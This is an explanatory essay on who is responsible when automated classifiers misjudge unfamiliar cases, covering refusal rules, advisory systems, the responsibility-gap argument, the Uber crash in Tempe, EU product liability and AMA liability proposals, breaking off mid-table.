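# Who is responsible when an automated decision system errs: systems that refuse in doubt and systems that only advise

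## What happens when a classifier meets something it was not trained on?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each object it receives to one of a fixed set of classes. The object may be a photograph of a mole, a patient's record or a loan application, and the classes may be a list of diagnoses or "approve" and "decline". Hospitals and banks use classifiers for judgements that trained people used to make, and automated cars depend on them to tell a pedestrian from a shadow. All classifiers make mistakes, and one kind arises when the object is unlike any of the examples the program learned from. Most classifiers give an answer anyway, and the answer is often wrong.

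Someone then has to answer for the harm, and it is not obvious who. Engineers have two standard ways to keep a responsible person involved in the decision. They can have the program pass uncertain cases to an expert instead of answering, or they can limit it to giving advice, so that a person makes every decision. In both cases that person has a demanding job, and most of the evidence on whether people can do it comes from medicine.

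### Why there is always an answer

Building a classifier starts with labelled examples: thousands of images, say, each with the class that an expert gave it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey of the field, write the aim as a formula. A loss function *l* sets a penalty for each wrong answer, and the algorithm looks for the program *f* with the smallest expected penalty,

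R(f) = E[l(f(X), Y)],

where X is the object, Y its true class, and E the average over the population that the examples represent. If every error costs 1 and every correct answer 0, R is just the error rate. The average covers that population and no other. A program can reach an excellent R and still do anything at all with objects from outside, because nothing in the training ever put a price on that.

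The last step of the calculation makes matters worse. The program computes a score for each class and converts the scores into shares that add up to one, usually by a formula called softmax. With two classes, harmless mole and melanoma, and scores *a* and *b*, the share for the mole is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Scores of 5 and 2 give the mole 95%, and so do scores of −5 and −8, because only the difference counts. Two very low scores could have meant "neither of these", but the division removes that information. Dhamija, Gunther and Boult (2019) write in *Improving Deep Network Robustness to Unknown Inputs with Objectosphere* that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes".

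In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Pete Warden recalls handing visitors at the company Jetpac a phone running AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. When they pointed it at a plate, the screen showed "Toilet seat". According to Warden, the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the image collection behind AlexNet, included no plates, and a toilet was the closest round white thing. Visitors who pointed the phone at their own faces got "Oxygen mask" or "Seat belt", because there was no category for people and many of the photographs of masks and belts included faces. Years later, the makers of a plant disease app came to him with the same problem. Their app did well on leaves but classified a computer keyboard as a damaged crop.

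Warden explains why adding an "unknown" class, the obvious fix, tends to disappoint. The developer has to fill the class with examples, but there are endless kinds of things that are not leaves, and it is unclear how many of each to include or what share of the training set they should make up. The worst problems come from things that closely resemble a listed class. If a dog breed missing from the list looks almost identical to a listed one, adding it to the unknown class will make the classifier mistake dogs of the listed breed for unknowns.

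So developers have mostly kept the fixed list. Bendale (2016) observed that the vast majority of recognition systems were built on the assumption that all categories are known beforehand, and that assumption is still in use. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a classifier for eight kinds of skin lesion and its test on a public set of 8,238 images. Before the test, the developers removed every image that fell outside the eight classes, which left 6,191. The score therefore excluded a quarter of the set, all of it images that the program could not have classified correctly.

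### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a clinic sends photographs of 10,000 skin lesions a year to a classification service. The developer trained the service's program on two classes, harmless moles and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). Of the 10,000 lesions, 9,800 belong to one of these classes. The other 200 are cases of a rare tumour that did not appear in the training data.

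Suppose one of the 9,800 is a mole with a slightly ragged edge and two shades of brown, and good dermatologists split evenly on whether it is an early melanoma. An ambiguous case like this is an object of a familiar kind that lies between classes, so even a perfect model could not classify it reliably from the photograph. One of the two available answers is correct, and a well-made program will give each a share near 50 percent.

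The rare tumour is an unfamiliar case, an object unlike the training data ("out-of-distribution" in the technical literature). Both available answers are wrong, but "harmless mole" is worse for the patient because it sends them home with the tumour, while "melanoma" leads to a biopsy that may well find it. The shares the program assigns to the two answers need not be close to 50 and 50. Ruggieri and Pugnana draw the difference as a map on which ambiguous objects sit close to the boundary between the classes, while unfamiliar ones sit far from all the training examples and possibly far from the boundary too. A program that measures only an object's distance from the boundary can therefore assign 99% to one of its classes when the patient's disease belongs to none of them.

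An unfamiliar case can also look ordinary. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a health-care model whose developers had to guard against cases where patients were younger than anyone in the training data. The right answer for such a patient may still be one of the answers the model can give, but the model has not been shown to work on people that young.

### What real systems do with unfamiliar cases

The closest real counterpart of the invented service is a contest that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration held in 2019. As Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) report in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, entrants received 25,331 training images of eight skin conditions. The test set also included a group of diseases absent from training. The entrants knew this in advance and could assign images to a ninth category, "not trained". On average,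 the 25 best algorithms put only 11% of the untrained cases in that category, the same share that random guessing among nine categories would produce. They called 47.1% of the untrained cases malignant, most often basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Combalia and colleagues suspect that colour caused the confusion, because basal cell carcinomas are pink and so were most of the untrained lesions. The winning team had collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to fill the ninth category, much as Warden's "unknown" class would require, yet the top algorithm identified only 1.6% of the untrained cases.

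The algorithms date from 2019, and the diseases they were not trained on were mainly scars and benign inflammations, so the typical error would have been a needless biopsy. In the invented service, the danger is a missed disease. The contest also left out borderline melanocytic lesions, a textbook ambiguous case, so its figures for the untrained group mostly reflect unfamiliarity rather than ambiguity.

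*esanum's Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* describes a smaller test involving a rare tumour. In 2021, Lloyd Steele of Queen Mary University of London and his colleagues tested two programs on 116 images. A certified app on sale to the public rated 5 of 28 Merkel cell carcinomas, a rare and aggressive cancer, as low-risk. A research model did not list that cancer among its five most likely diagnoses for any of the 28, possibly because its training data had no examples of it. The app's result looks better partly because it reports a level of risk instead of a disease, and a "high risk" rating is useful even for a tumour the program was not trained on. But the app also rated 62.2% of the harmless lesions as high-risk, and a program that gives that rating so often will flag many rare tumours by chance.

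Current general-purpose models take images and text and answer in words, so no softmax over eight diseases prevents them from writing "none of these", but they often don't write it when they should. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested this by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions about videos. Without a hint, the models pointed out that the answer was missing in 0 to 2.4% of cases. When "None of the above" was added to the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro selected it 60.6% of the time and GPT-4o 31%, while several small open models stayed near 10%. An instruction to check the options one by one raised one model from 17.4% to 48.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that long training on multiple-choice tasks may have taught the models to always pick something, and they warn that newer models may behave differently. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026),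 in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, got similar figures with photographs of birds and dogs. Small open models chose "None of the above" in 3 to 33.5% of the cases where it was the only valid answer.

Neither test is medical. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders (2026)* is more relevant to medicine. It reports that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, labelled nearly all images of lupus of the skin as basal cell carcinoma, which was also the most common error in the contest seven years earlier. Lupus may have been rare or missing in the training data, but this is a guess because the full list of that data is not public. On the whole, the newer models have more freedom to decline than the old ones, but those in these tests seldom did so unless prompted.

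### Three ways to share out the decisions

Designs for handling such cases differ in who decides each one. In a fully automatic system, the program's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. All 10,000 patients of the invented service get the program's diagnosis, and the 200 with the rare tumour get one of two wrong diagnoses. People chose the classes and switched the service on, but nobody looks at the individual patient's lesion.

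A system that refuses in doubt decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a dermatologist, who decides them without an answer from the program. The rule for refusing therefore determines who decides about a rare tumour, and a rule that sends a ragged mole to the dermatologist may leave the tumour to the program.

In an advisory system, the dermatologist decides all 10,000 cases. The program suggests an answer for each, which the dermatologist is free to ignore. For many of the 200, it suggests a wrong answer with high confidence.

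Real services sometimes combine designs. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* describes SkinVision, a phone app that first checks whether a photograph is sharp and centred, and requests another if it is not. This is a form of refusal, but it screens for bad photographs rather than unfamiliar diseases. The app then immediately rates the risk as low or high, as a fully automatic system would. A team of dermatologists reviews every picture and, if they disagree with the app's rating, sends the user a correction within 48 hours, so the user may have only the app's rating for up to two days.

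### Four parties, and four meanings of "responsible"

A wrong diagnosis can involve four parties. The developer built the program and put it on the market. The deployer, here the clinic and in other cases a bank, put it to use. The expert user, such as the dermatologist, works with the program and is qualified to decide the case without it. The affected person is the patient, or the applicant who does not get the loan. A hospital that builds its own program is both developer and deployer, and a fully automatic system may have no expert user.

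Calling any of them "responsible" can mean at least four things. Anything that helped cause the harm is causally responsible, including a program or a blurred lens. Moral blame applies only to a person who did something wrong and could have known better and acted otherwise. A professional duty comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong; a dermatologist owes the patient a careful examination whether or not the lesion turns out to matter. Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm, and the law sometimes imposes it on people whom nobody would blame. If an engineer left the rare tumour out of the training data because no hospital had pictures of it, the engineer helped cause the harm but is perhaps not to blame, and the engineer's employer may still have to pay compensation.

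In *The Origin of Patterns* (2021), Duin argues that the patterns we recognise originate in the mind of the observer. On this view, an expert who recognises a tissue sample directly is fully responsible for any mistake, but a user who works through a sensor and somebody else's algorithm has to rely on their output. Duin sees two ways to hand responsibility back to the user: the system can refuse to decide when in doubt, or it can give only advice. Both require the user to be "a responsible expert". Fully automatic systems are worse placed with new objects, he adds, because an expert may notice that a case lies outside his training, whereas the machine has to decide regardless. His example of how people should use such aids is a parking sensor that beeps at bushes the driver could safely ignore and misses low obstacles he could hit. A driver who has learned these limits by practice parks better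 than he would without the aid, and better than one who trusts it blindly. Users who skip that practice depend on a system that may behave unexpectedly, and Duin considers the designer responsible for the errors in that case. He therefore wants training and tests for users, and expects a tissue classifier to be useful to pathologists only after they have trained with it.

Duin calls the essay a personal view, and its small experiments on slides of colon tissue do not test this part of the essay. He also uses "responsible" in several senses. The "responsible expert" has competence and a professional duty, whereas the designer who is "responsible for errors" might be a cause of the harm, a person to blame or a defendant in court. Giving users the freedom to decide can establish the duty without settling who is to blame or liable.

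His factual premise, that an expert may notice what the machine cannot, has some support. In the skin-lesion contest, 18 dermatologists sorted images into the same nine categories as the algorithms. They identified 26% of the cases the algorithms had not been trained on, while the algorithms identified 6%. The dermatologists still misclassified about three in four of these cases, though they were working from single photographs, without seeing the patient.

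## Who is responsible when a fully automatic system gets an unfamiliar case wrong?

Suppose the clinic in the skin-lesion example runs the service without a dermatologist. A patient with the rare tumour sends in a photograph, the program classifies the lesion as a harmless mole, and nobody looks at it again until the tumour has spread. The developer and the clinic both helped cause this. It is harder to say whether anyone is to blame, and there is a well-known argument that nobody is.

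### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias published the argument in 2004, in *The Responsibility Gap*. In outline it runs as follows.

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer determines how the machine behaves and describes it in a manual. An operator who ignores the manual is to blame for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is to blame.
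3. Nobody writes the rules that a learning machine follows. They come from its examples and its experience, and in a neural network they exist only as a mass of numbers that no engineer can read as rules.
4. The manufacturer and the operator therefore cannot predict what the machine will do in a new situation, and they cannot step in to prevent it.
5. So for some of the harm that such machines cause, nobody meets the condition in step 1.

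Matthias writes that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He says society must either stop using learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

Part of the argument concerns machines that keep learning after they are sold, so that even thorough testing beforehand reveals little about what they will do later. But developers of medical classifiers usually freeze the program before release, so they can test the exact version that will be used on patients. This gives them back a good deal of control over familiar cases. It helps much less with unfamiliar ones, because a test set collected in the same way as the training data will lack the same diseases.

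Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue against closing the gap by blaming the program itself. They hold that a moral agent must be able to deliberate and must be aware of its decisions as its own, and that AI systems lack this awareness. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, however, have defended a "mind-less morality" that does not require such awareness. But the case against blaming programs is also partly practical. Punishing a person shows society that somebody did wrong and gives people a motive to follow the rules, while punishing a program does neither. People can instead suspend, reprogram or ban a dangerous program, much as courts can order security measures for dangerous offenders who are too ill to be accountable. Verdicchio and Perin leave the duties with the people who design, sell and use the system, and they argue against fully automated systems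 in medicine altogether.

### Was the error really unforeseeable?

Step 1 of Matthias's argument requires more knowledge than ordinary blame does. A builder who leaves an open pit beside a school is to blame if a child falls in, even though he couldn't know which child it would be, because he could foresee that kind of accident. The developer of the skin-lesion service cannot predict the program's answer for a particular tumour, but anyone who trains a program on two classes and releases it to the public can foresee that some patients will have something else and that the program will still pick one of the two. The organisers of the 2019 skin-lesion contest designed part of their test around this problem.

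This reply moves the blame from the single answer to the decision to release the program. A developer is to blame if they made that decision carelessly, but may not be if they took care. Suppose the clinic's patients have no dermatologist within reach, and the program sends home 120 of the 200 people with the rare tumour and refers the other 80 for a biopsy. That could still be far better for the patients than no service. If the developer took care, the 120 are harmed although nobody has done wrong, so part of the gap remains. But a good drug with a rare side effect leaves the same gap, which has little to do with machines that learn.

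The point about control has a similar answer. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of the crash, but people blame him for having driven after drinking. Likewise, somebody at the developer or the clinic chose to put the program into use without a way to refuse cases, and so gave up control they could have kept. But this choice made a difference only if some workable rule for refusing would have passed this tumour to a dermatologist. If every available rule would have let it through at 99% confidence, the patient would have gone home anyway.

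The choice may also have been divided among several people. One team picked the classes, another collected the images, a manager set the release date, and a committee at the clinic signed the contract. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It makes it hard to blame individuals, but it is much less of an obstacle to holding the company or the clinic responsible as an organisation.

### Four gaps instead of one

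In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers several different problems. The table applies their distinctions to the skin-lesion service.

| Gap | What is missing | In the skin-lesion service |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it would be fair to blame or punish | Everyone took reasonable care, and the patient still went home with the tumour |
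| Moral accountability | People who understand the system well enough to explain and reflect on what they did with it | The clinic's manager cannot tell the patient why the program answered "harmless mole" |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A public health service runs the clinic, and no official can justify the result to a parliament |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties towards others and are able and motivated to fulfil them before harm occurs | No engineer thought it was their job to ask about diseases outside the two classes |

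Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the program came with a good explanation of its answers, the manager could talk to the patient, but there would still be nobody to blame. If the developer gave one engineer the job of worrying about missing diseases, fewer patients would come to harm, but that would not help a patient who is already ill.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want people to design the whole arrangement, including the staff, for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and at least one person involved in its design or use has to understand what it can do and their responsibility for it. A fully automatic clinic can appoint someone to satisfy the second condition. The first is harder to satisfy, because a disease missing from the program is a reason to doubt its answer, and the program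 cannot respond to that reason.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the software did.

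The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two until 2.6 seconds before the impact, when it changed to "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so for much of the time it treated her as stationary. It detected that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking because false alarms were common, and the delay used up nearly all the remaining time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

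Uber's design made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road was an unfamiliar case for the program, even though people cross this way every day. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classes the program would assign to her, but anyone could have foreseen that it would eventually encounter such a pedestrian. The case therefore supports the reply to Matthias. It also shows that people had made many of the decisive choices long before that night.

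An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, so the car wasn't strictly fully automatic. She was streaming a television show on her phone. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with the complacency that sets in when people supervise a machine that mostly works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators per car to one.

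The legal consequences were heavier for the operator, Vasquez, than for Uber. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 the prosecutor in charge, Sheila Polk of Yavapai County, wrote that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of 2020. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide that same year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in her position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system that they only partly control. If a car had no operator, a prosecutor would have to examine the earlier decisions that the Safety Board listed as contributing factors.

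### Compensation without blame

Uber paid Herzberg's family without any court finding that the company had done wrong. Strict product liability makes something similar the general rule. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, the victim instead has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, however careful the manufacturer was. The usual justification is that the manufacturer profits from the product, is in the best position to make it safer, and can insure against claims and spread the cost over all its customers.

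The European Union has had such a rule since 1985, but its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles this by explicitly including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. Products from before the deadline stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both for years.

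Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider the instructions, the uses that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee and any ability of the product to go on learning. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court also considers its failure to do so. Manufacturers can no longer defend themselves by arguing that a defect appeared only after the sale if it comes from software under their control, for instance from an update or from the lack of one that safety required.

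For patients, the rules on evidence may matter more. Someone suing over the missed tumour cannot see the training data, and experts who could analyse the program are expensive. If the claim is plausible, the court can now order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. This evidence could include the list of diseases in the training set, as well as test results and internal warnings about diseases outside it.

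The directive also requires courts to presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

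One missed tumour does not make the program defective, since no diagnostic test is always right and nobody is entitled to expect that. The patient would have a stronger claim against the design, because the program assigned 99% to "harmless mole" for a disease it had no examples of and had no way to answer otherwise. The developer could plead that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence, and it looks weak here anyway. It depends on the scientific knowledge available, not on what the developer knew, and Bendale had described the problem with fixed lists of classes by 2016. It is still unclear how courts will apply these rules to unfamiliar cases.

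The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a person whom an automatic credit-scoring system wrongly turns down has to rely on other law, such as data protection. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a patient who thinks the clinic used a sound program badly generally has to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

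Responsibility is less settled elsewhere. In a survey by the World Health Organization's European office, published in November 2025, only four countries in the region reported having liability standards for errors by AI systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear in the United States who should set the rules, who should validate the models and who should pay when things go wrong.

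### "Outside the intended use"

The developer of the skin-lesion service can point out that it sold a program for telling moles from melanomas. The patient had neither, so the clinic used the program for something it was not meant to do. This is a good defence for some exclusions. If the program is labelled "adults only" and the clinic screens a child, the clinic had the information it needed and ignored it.

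The rare tumour is different, because nobody can apply that exclusion without already knowing what the lesion is, which is what the patient came to find out. Becker's Hospital Review recommends that clinicians not base a decision on a tool when the case falls outside its intended use. This is sensible advice when someone is there to notice such a case, but a fully automatic service has no such person. A developer that sells a program to run alone can foresee that patients with other diseases will use it, and foreseeable use is what counts under the European directive.

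Developers can also use contracts to protect themselves from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. A developer who sells a fully automatic system can hardly rely on such a clause, because no doctor makes the final decision. In the EU, the directive also bars manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract, although a developer and a hospital can still agree which of them ultimately bears the cost.

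### "It was approved"

The clinic will say that it bought an approved product and followed the manual. It has no engineers and no access to the training data, so it can reasonably argue that buyers should be able to rely on approval.

However, regulators approve a program based on tests with a particular group of patients, and the clinic's own patients may differ from them. If the rare tumour is more common in the clinic's region, the clinic is better placed to know this than a regulator or a developer abroad. The clinic also decides whether to run the program without dermatologists, a use that approval as an aid for them does not cover. Becker's Hospital Review therefore says that health systems should be responsible for careful purchasing, local validation, training and how the tool fits into daily work.

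Some widely used programs never received regulatory approval. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an external test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Hospitals used it as decision support without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so they were responsible for checking it.

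Hospitals already bear some of this responsibility in law. According to the American Council on Science and Health, a review of 51 US court cases involving software with a "human in the loop" found that patients harmed by defective care-management software may sue both the developer and the hospital, the latter over how it selected, maintained or updated the software. California's new laws go further. According to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026), hospitals and clinics will have to answer, alongside developers, for how AI behaves in patient care.

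Approval can protect a manufacturer from liability better than it protects a clinic. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's strictest procedure blocks many state-law claims against the maker. Many AI devices reach the market by easier routes, which that ruling does not automatically cover.

### "I made no decision"

A nurse who photographed the lesion and handed over the printout can truthfully say that she decided nothing about it. Hers is the strongest of the three defences against blame, because she had no answer of her own to compare with the program's and no authority to overrule it. Doctors can be in the same position without knowing it. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts worry about triage software misjudging how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing.

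The defence covers only the classification. The nurse may still have had to check that the photograph was sharp and that the patient met the conditions on the label. If she saw a bleeding, fast-growing lump and told nobody because the printout read "harmless mole", she neglected a duty she would have had without the program. Vasquez could not use the defence at all, because watching the road was her job.

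Legal liability does not always follow these distinctions. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry. He says that in most US states, health care providers are liable if a patient is harmed while they are using an AI tool. If something goes bad, he says, "Right now it's the health system" that is responsible. He also describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control and answer for software that acts more independently.

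### Developers who accept liability

At least one developer of a fully automatic system has offered to pay for its errors. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take the pictures, and the program tells them either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year. No doctor interprets the images. If the images are too poor, the program gives no result.

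Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues tested the program on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) reports that, among the 819 patients who could be analysed, the program detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. Abràmoff, Danny Tobey and Danton Char argue in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) that the creator of an autonomous system should assume liability for harm it causes when used properly. The company took out malpractice insurance to cover this liability.

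The developer's promise applies only "in proper use". When the FDA announced its decision, it listed patients whom clinics should not screen with the program, among them pregnant women with diabetes, people with persistent vision loss or floaters, and anyone who had had laser treatment or surgery in the eye. Clinic staff can check most of these by asking, so they are fairer exclusions than one covering any tumour the developer had no pictures of. But the program looks only for retinopathy. A patient with healthy blood vessels and a tumour at the back of the eye may get a negative result that is correct for retinopathy, and the developer's promise probably does not extend to the tumour. The company has insured a known error rate on a familiar kind of patient, but most of the risk from unfamiliar ones stays with the clinic and the patient.

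In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A renewal is a narrower task than a diagnosis, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone. An unfamiliar case might be a patient who has developed a new illness since the last prescription and doesn't mention it.

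Anderson told Tanner that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah was considering shared liability. He takes this as a sign that more technology companies will accept part of the risk, particularly for "semi-autonomous" uses. The insurance provides money for a claim, but it does not settle whether the company or the original prescriber would be responsible for a particular error, or how the state's exemption would affect that. The answer would depend on the policy, the agreement with the state and perhaps a court's ruling.

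### How the American Medical Association would divide it

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, released a framework for AI that performs clinical functions itself. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* explains that it directs health care providers to assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is voluntary, and KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* notes that it sets no requirements for physicians or developers.

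The AMA followed with an issue brief on liability on Thursday, 29 October, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). The brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's central claim as being that physicians should not have to stand between the software and the patient when much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control. The brief also criticises indemnification clauses, which can let a vendor make its customer cover the cost of claims against the vendor, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Tanner reports the general principle that accountability should go to the party best placed to understand a tool's risks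 and to prevent or reduce the harm.

Matthias's argument also depends on knowledge and control, but he asks whether anyone had enough of them to deserve blame, and the answer may be no. The AMA compares the parties to find who had the most, so it can always name someone to pay, even when blaming them would be unfair. For the missed tumour, the developer would come first, because it knew the training classes and could have built in a way to refuse. The clinic would come next, because it chose to run the program alone.

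The AMA has an interest in the outcome because it represents physicians, who pay less when developers and hospitals pay more. In November it went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that it wants manufacturers and vendors to pay instead, along with any hospital or insurer that required the product's use, and wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance. The AMA also maintains the billing codes used in US health care. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal to let hospitals bill for analyses that an algorithm produces without a physician, so the AMA is helping to create a market for systems whose errors it does not want physicians to pay for.

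For a fully automatic system, the AMA's position is easy to defend despite that interest, because no physician took part in the decision. It is harder to defend when a physician saw the output and could have checked it, because a shield from liability would weaken a reason to check. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that even at the AMA's own panel, one speaker told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

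Bettelheim writes that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to spot from outside. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Yet monitoring after release is one of the few ways to discover which diseases a program was never trained on before it gives many patients a wrong answer.

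## When does a system refuse, and does it refuse the unfamiliar cases?

Whether refusal would have helped the patient with the missed tumour depends on the rule for refusing. Under the usual rule, the program refuses when its confidence falls below a limit. This works for ambiguous cases, but not for a tumour that the program confidently misclassifies. Other rules are designed to detect unfamiliar cases directly. They catch some, but nobody can guarantee how many. Tests from 2026 suggest that medical programs often answer even ambiguous cases that they should refuse.

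### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a refusal costs *d*, which stands for the dermatologist's time and the patient's wait. If the most likely class has probability *p*, an answer naming that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

Naming any less likely class would cost more. A refusal costs d whatever the lesion turns out to be. The program should therefore refuse when 1 − p is greater than d, which is the same as

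p < 1 − d.

With d = 0.2, the limit is 80%. If a lesion has a 0.7 probability of being a mole and a 0.3 probability of being a melanoma, the expected loss is 0.3 for answering "harmless mole", 0.7 for answering "melanoma" and 0.2 for refusing, so the program refuses. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the expected loss for answering "harmless mole" would be only 0.1, and the program would answer.

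Somebody has to choose d, because it cannot be derived mathematically. Setting d at 0.2 means accepting up to five referrals to avoid one wrong diagnosis. A clinic whose dermatologist has a long waiting list might choose a higher value, and the clinic would then be responsible for the extra errors.

The simple version also ignores that some errors are worse than others. If we rate the harm of a missed melanoma at 10 and of a needless biopsy at 1, calling a lesion harmless when it has a 3% chance of being a melanoma does an average harm of 0.3. The program should then refuse if refusing does less harm than that, even though it is 97% confident that the lesion is harmless.

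If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower expected loss. In practice they are the program's own estimates, so the rule depends on how well the program is calibrated. A well-calibrated program is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. If only 60% are right, it will answer many cases that it should have refused.

### What refusals cost and what they gain

Two numbers describe a refusing system. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, write them with a function g, which is 1 when the program answers and 0 when it refuses:

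coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[l(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here l is the penalty for errors from the training formula, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

A simplified clinic shows how the two numbers move together. Suppose the program measures a single number x on each lesion, and moles and melanomas are equally common. For moles, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1, and for melanomas one with mean +1. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The density of melanomas at x is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2), and the density of moles to exp(−(x + 1)²/2). Dividing the melanoma density by the sum of the two gives the probability of melanoma:

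1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

At x = 0.3 this is about 0.65. With d = 0.2 the program refuses, because neither class reaches a probability of 80%. The same is true for every x between −0.69 and 0.69. The table shows what happens at other values of d.

| Cost of a refusal (d) | Program refuses when x is between | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | never | 100% | 15.9% |
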